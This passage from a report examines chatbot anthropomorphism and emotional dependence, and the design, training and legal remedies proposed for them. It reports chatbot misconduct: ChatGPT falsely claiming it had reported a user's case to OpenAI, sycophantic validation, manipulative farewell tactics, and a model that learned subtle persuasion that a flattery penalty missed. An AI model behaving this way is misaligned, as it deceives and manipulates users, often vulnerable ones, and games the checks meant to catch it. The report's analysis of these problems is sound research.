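A notice helps someone who has mistaken a program for a person, as Bobrow's vice-president did, but people who already know they are talking to a program may still respond to it socially. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues told 1,100 people in ten countries that they would be talking to a chatbot, and instructed the chatbot, GPT-4o, not to pretend to be human. After about four minutes of conversation on everyday subjects such as food, 68% of participants rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike. On a similar five-point scale, 75% rated it as conscious.

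The second figure is weak evidence that people believed the chatbot had inner experience. When the researchers asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% of participants mentioned consciousness. They more often mentioned things that a notice doesn't change: the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (22.5%).

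Explaining how a system works may not help either. Freire and colleagues cite a study in which students spent a week learning to program Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Afterwards they thought Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they did not see it as significantly less human. Freire and colleagues also describe three proposals by the philosopher Jonathan Birch for breaking the illusion, all of which still need testing. A company could explain the illusion before the first conversation, have the chatbot step out of character from time to time, or regularly ask users to adjust its personality, as players do with video game characters. ELIZA's teaching mode gave users similar control in the 1960s.

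Reminders could even do harm, according to a February 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology (summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). People in relationships with chatbots know their companions are not human and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it is a machine and won't judge or tease them, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer. A reminder might therefore strengthen the attachment. It might also make an isolated person feel more alone, by pointing out that their only source of support is not a person. In the most extreme cases, the researchers fear it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

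The claim that people know the chatbot isn't real is well supported, for example by the Reddit user who found that knowing this was the hardest part. The predicted harms are plausible but untested, since this was an opinion paper. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, by contrast, recommends replacing one-time notices with regular reminders. A company could help settle the question by showing reminders to a random half of its users and comparing how distressed the two groups were over the following days. By varying the timing of reminders, such a trial could also test when companies should pause them, which Laestadius wants to know.

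A more useful notice might describe what the chatbot can and can't do. Allan Brooks knew that ChatGPT was a machine, but he believed its claim that it had reported his case to OpenAI. Adler recommends that companies give a chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly test whether it describes them accurately. That would correct a false belief that users act on, sometimes in an emergency.

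### Less human-like wording

Companies can also remove some of the cues that make a chatbot seem human. In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave 2,400 people in six countries different versions of the same chatbot. The most human-like version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, varied its speed, expressed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least human-like one had a robot emoji and kept to the facts in a neutral tone.

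People rated the human-like version 0.39 points more humanlike on the five-point scale, but no more intelligent, competent or conscious. They sent it more messages, by 0.25 standard deviations, but did not trust it more. In a game where they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, they gave both versions practically the same amount. People would therefore probably talk less to a plainer chatbot but trust it just as much, at least in a few minutes of small talk. Human-like design made Brazilians more inclined to use the chatbot again, while Japanese participants were less inclined to return to a version with the human-like style but not the warmth. With only about 100 people per version in each country, these differences are tentative.

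It is less clear whether users would be less satisfied. In the first experiment, 76% of participants said they would prefer a more human-like AI system than the one they had just used. However, people do not consistently choose human-like wording when they compare actual replies. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured how human a text sounds by asking a small language model, GPT-2, who was more likely to have said it:

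human-like tone = log [P("he said" or "she said", then the text) ÷ P("it said", then the text)]

On the scale of human-likeness, a greeting such as "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below it. In five large collections of people's choices between two replies, the preferred reply was on average slightly less human-like. The two replies often came from different models, which weakens the comparison. In one pair, the losing reply came from an early model that gave its age as 30, and people may have rejected it because it was wrong.

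The researchers' other test avoids this problem because it compares two versions of one model. They retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 500 pairs of replies in which people had preferred the less human-like one. They then showed people both versions' replies to 500 requests, chosen because the retrained model sounded noticeably less human. People preferred the retrained model for 40% of the requests and the original for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some found the retrained model clearer, and one wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry". Others found the original more friendly and engaging.

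These were judgements of single replies, mostly to general requests, and someone who wants comfort may judge differently. *HumT DumT* cites research in which people preferred more empathetic language for emotional support. But *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a pilot study of exercise-coaching chatbots in which participants found the version without empathy more enjoyable and satisfying. The empathetic version expressed empathy in every message and wrote longer replies, so its length may have been the problem. One participant found the version without empathy "very rote". In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, people came to like the colder models more over time, so a short test may exaggerate how much plainer wording reduces a model's appeal.

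Removing a chatbot's face or name would probably achieve little if its tone stayed the same. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested eight combinations of photo, name and writing style on 1,256 people, and writing style made the most difference to how human the chatbot seemed. The combinations explained only 1.6% of the variation in people's ratings, so most of the variation came from other things, such as differences between the people.

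Plainer wording also can't remove every reason for turning to a machine. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports on people who had daily personal conversations for a month with a chatbot that wasn't instructed to provide emotional support. Their preference for seeking support from humans fell by 10.3%, and their preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among people who could talk about anything, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. Some participants may simply have found that the chatbot gave good advice.

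### Breaks, limits and goodbyes

Other remedies try to interrupt use or remove what rewards it. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has shown the message "is this a good time for a break?" during long sessions, as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's New 'Break Reminders' Aim to Protect Users from ChatGPT Overdependence*. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) mentions these reminders but gives no figures on whether people who see them stop. The reminders don't change how rewarding the next message is, because a user who dismisses one gets the same reply as before.

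An article in Tech Policy Press proposes stricter, fixed limits: ending conversations after a set time, capping the number per day and erasing the chatbot's memory. It accepts that users may be frustrated and find ways around them. A daily cap would prevent someone from chatting all night but, like deleting and reinstalling an app, it probably would not extinguish the habit. It can also cut off a person in distress mid-conversation. Data & Society suggests the gentler measure of making the chatbot less engaging as a session goes on.

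Interruptions can also encourage people to think rather than stop using the chatbot. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes six small obstacles meant to direct users' attention back to the task and their own reasoning. The designers rejected several earlier ideas, including randomly capitalised letters, shaking text and symbols replacing some nouns, because they made answers too hard to read. An obstacle that only annoys people would reduce use, but it would also make the chatbot worse for those who use it sensibly.

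The case for neutral farewells is stronger. Replacing a teaser with a plain farewell doesn't remove any help the user asked for, and Flourish already does not use such tactics. Auditors can also check the change easily by saying goodbye to a chatbot a few hundred times and counting the replies that try to keep the conversation going. However, De Freitas and colleagues did not test whether neutral farewells reduce use or improve wellbeing over months.

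### Changing what training rewards

Neither a notice nor a time limit removes flattery from the replies. Yet flattery may matter more than most other features. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults described how 15 aspects of chatbot design affected their use. Only one, validation, distinguished those who felt dependent on chatbots from those who did not. If 15 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

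1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

The researchers reduced this risk by requiring each result to pass a second test, but that test used the same people's answers. The finding is also only a correlation, though it fits the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in which people were more inclined to return to a chatbot that agreed with them.

A company can train against flattery by subtracting a penalty from each reply's score. If r is the rating that users are likely to give, s is a detector's estimate that the reply is sycophantic, and λ is the size of the penalty, then

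score = r − λs

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan and λ is 0.2. With invented numbers:

| Reply | r | s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the plan brilliant | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Points out the main flaw | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Praises the user's instincts and skips over the flaw | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

The penalty makes honest criticism score higher than open flattery, but subtle flattery scores highest because the detector mostly misses it. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when their booking model stopped lying and learned to persuade users not to book. A penalty works only on the flattery its detector catches, so a company has to keep checking for new forms after each round of training.

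Companies could also ask users to rate conversations later. Since the appeal of warmth faded during Kirk and colleagues' trial, a company that trained on later ratings would put much less weight on warmth. Delayed ratings are harder to use, though. Fewer people answer, and if a user regrets a month of conversations, the company still has to work out which of several hundred replies caused the regret.

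Companies can also change how they judge the finished product. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares more about whether people have done what they came for than about how long they stay. OpenAI still tracks how often they return.

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. The test looks for replies that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, for example at the expense of the user's relationships with other people. OpenAI published three results for an updated GPT-5:

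| How OpenAI measured it | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from users' conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | About 80% fewer undesired replies |
| Automated test on difficult conversations | Previous GPT-5 | 97% acceptable replies, up from 50% |
| Ratings by clinicians of 507 replies | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |

On the automated test, unacceptable replies fell from 50% to 3%. The clinicians found a much smaller improvement, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than the first GPT-5 in this respect. The conversations differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about the automated score. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across the sensitive topics they rated.

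All three measurements came from OpenAI, which wrote the definitions and recruited the clinicians. eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* criticised the company for revealing very little about how it trains, measures or audits ChatGPT's empathy. Huang and colleagues provide some outside evidence of progress. They found that GPT-6 Astra broke their rules against flattery and false intimacy less often than GPT-5.5 did, but they did not measure whether users became less dependent.

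OpenAI has since started to forecast how a new model will behave in ordinary use. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it had the largest GPT-5.6 model rewrite the last reply in past conversations with GPT-5.5, then used software to label the results. It predicted that the share of unacceptable replies about mental health would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. This method has the advantage of using real requests instead of invented ones. But because it replaces only one reply, it can't show how a user would change over weeks with the new model, the kind of period in which dependence develops.

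### What California requires

California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *SB 243* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis for legislators, describes the law's main requirements. A company must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could otherwise think it was human. It must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If it knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must also report each year on how they handle suicidal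 users.

An adult who already understands that a companion is software therefore need not receive any notice. The three-hour reminder will also reach only the few heaviest users, who may need it most. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) cites an estimate that the average Character.AI user spends about two hours a day on the service, so a child with average use would not see the reminder even if they spent those two hours in one sitting.

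### The reward clause that California dropped

An earlier draft went further and tried to regulate conditioning directly. It required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" and from encouraging people to use it more. An analysis by the California Legislature described the restriction on rewards as a limit on a "variable reinforcement schedule". In Skinner's terms, the draft restricted variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules but not fixed ones.

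The clause was in the version of 3 July 2025 but had been removed by 4 September. The two legislative analyses from September do not explain why. One likely reason is that it was difficult to apply. *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots* (Bellan, 2025) reports that the bill's co-author Josh Becker defended the narrower version by saying that companies could feasibly comply with it.

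The clause also drew a free speech objection from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. The Foundation argued that because the clause restricted speech, the state would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. It doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify restricting what adults could use. Legislators had reason to take a constitutional challenge seriously, because a court had already blocked the state's law against addictive social media feeds.

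The clause would probably have missed much of what keeps people using chatbots. It could have covered Linky's random cards, but not daily bonuses, which follow a fixed schedule, or agreement with the user, which chatbots offer almost every time. The Choice Engineering Competition showed that a program can steer people effectively with regular rewards. But a strict reading of the clause might have covered ordinary variation in the quality of a chatbot's answers, which no company can eliminate. A rule against selling random rewards inside companion apps would have been narrower and easier to enforce.

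The same amendments removed independent audits and limited the regular reminders to users known to be minors. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support, partly because companies can easily avoid learning a user's age. In 2026 the California Senate considered another bill that would tighten the rules on sexually explicit conversations with minors.

### New York, the European Union and China

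New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires more reminders than California's. According to Freire and colleagues, a companion must tell every user, adult or child, that they are not communicating with a human. It must do this at the start of an interaction, though it need not repeat this opening reminder on the same day, and again every three hours if the conversation continues. The law therefore covers the users Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about, who already know they are talking to an AI and may find the reminder painful.

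The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious from the context, a duty scheduled to begin in August 2026. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator would not have to prove that a company meant to manipulate anyone, but would have to show that the technique impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and was at least likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot's goodbye that keeps someone talking for another minute would rarely meet that standard, even though it is manipulative in the ordinary sense.

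China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft addressed reinforcement more directly than the American laws do. It said companies should not design such services to replace social contact or induce dependence. Services would have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Emotional companions would also have to offer users an easy way to leave and not obstruct those who wanted to. The last requirement is close to a ban on the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found.

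| | Who must be told it is an AI | Rule on manipulation or leaving | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Users who could be misled, and known minors | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | All users of companions | None | In force since November 2025 |
| EU AI Act | People to whom it is not obvious | Ban on manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Ban since February 2025; disclosure scheduled for August 2026 |
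| China, draft rules | All users | No design for dependence; no obstruction of leaving | Draft published December 2025 |

### Paternalism and the line between manipulation and service

One objection to these rules is that they are paternalistic, because adults should be free to choose how to spend their time, including with a flattering machine. This objection is strongest against daily caps and bans on whole kinds of chatbot, which override the choices of people who use them without harm. It is weaker against a rule that only stops companies from trying to keep users who have said goodbye, because those users have already chosen to leave.

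People can also lose support that they value. The reactions to the changes in Replika and GPT-4o show that suddenly making a chatbot colder can cause real distress, even if the new version would be better for a new user. A company could reduce this distress by warning people in advance, changing the chatbot gradually, or applying the new design only to new accounts. These measures would leave the most attached users with the old design for longest, so a company would have to weigh the distress of changing it against the risk of keeping it.

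The hardest problem is distinguishing manipulation from good service. TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 243, asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview meets a user's "social needs" and so counts as a companion. The dropped clause's ban on encouraging more use had a similar problem. A language-learning chatbot that suggests another lesson tomorrow and a companion that pleads with a lonely person not to leave both encourage more use.

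One possible test is whether the chatbot's behaviour conflicts with what the user has said they want. A learner who has set a goal of practising daily would probably welcome a reminder, while a person who has said they need to sleep would not welcome a teaser. This test works less well for flattery, because people often want it at the time, as they did in the quarrel experiments. Identifying the harm would require asking them again after they had seen how the advice affected the relationship.
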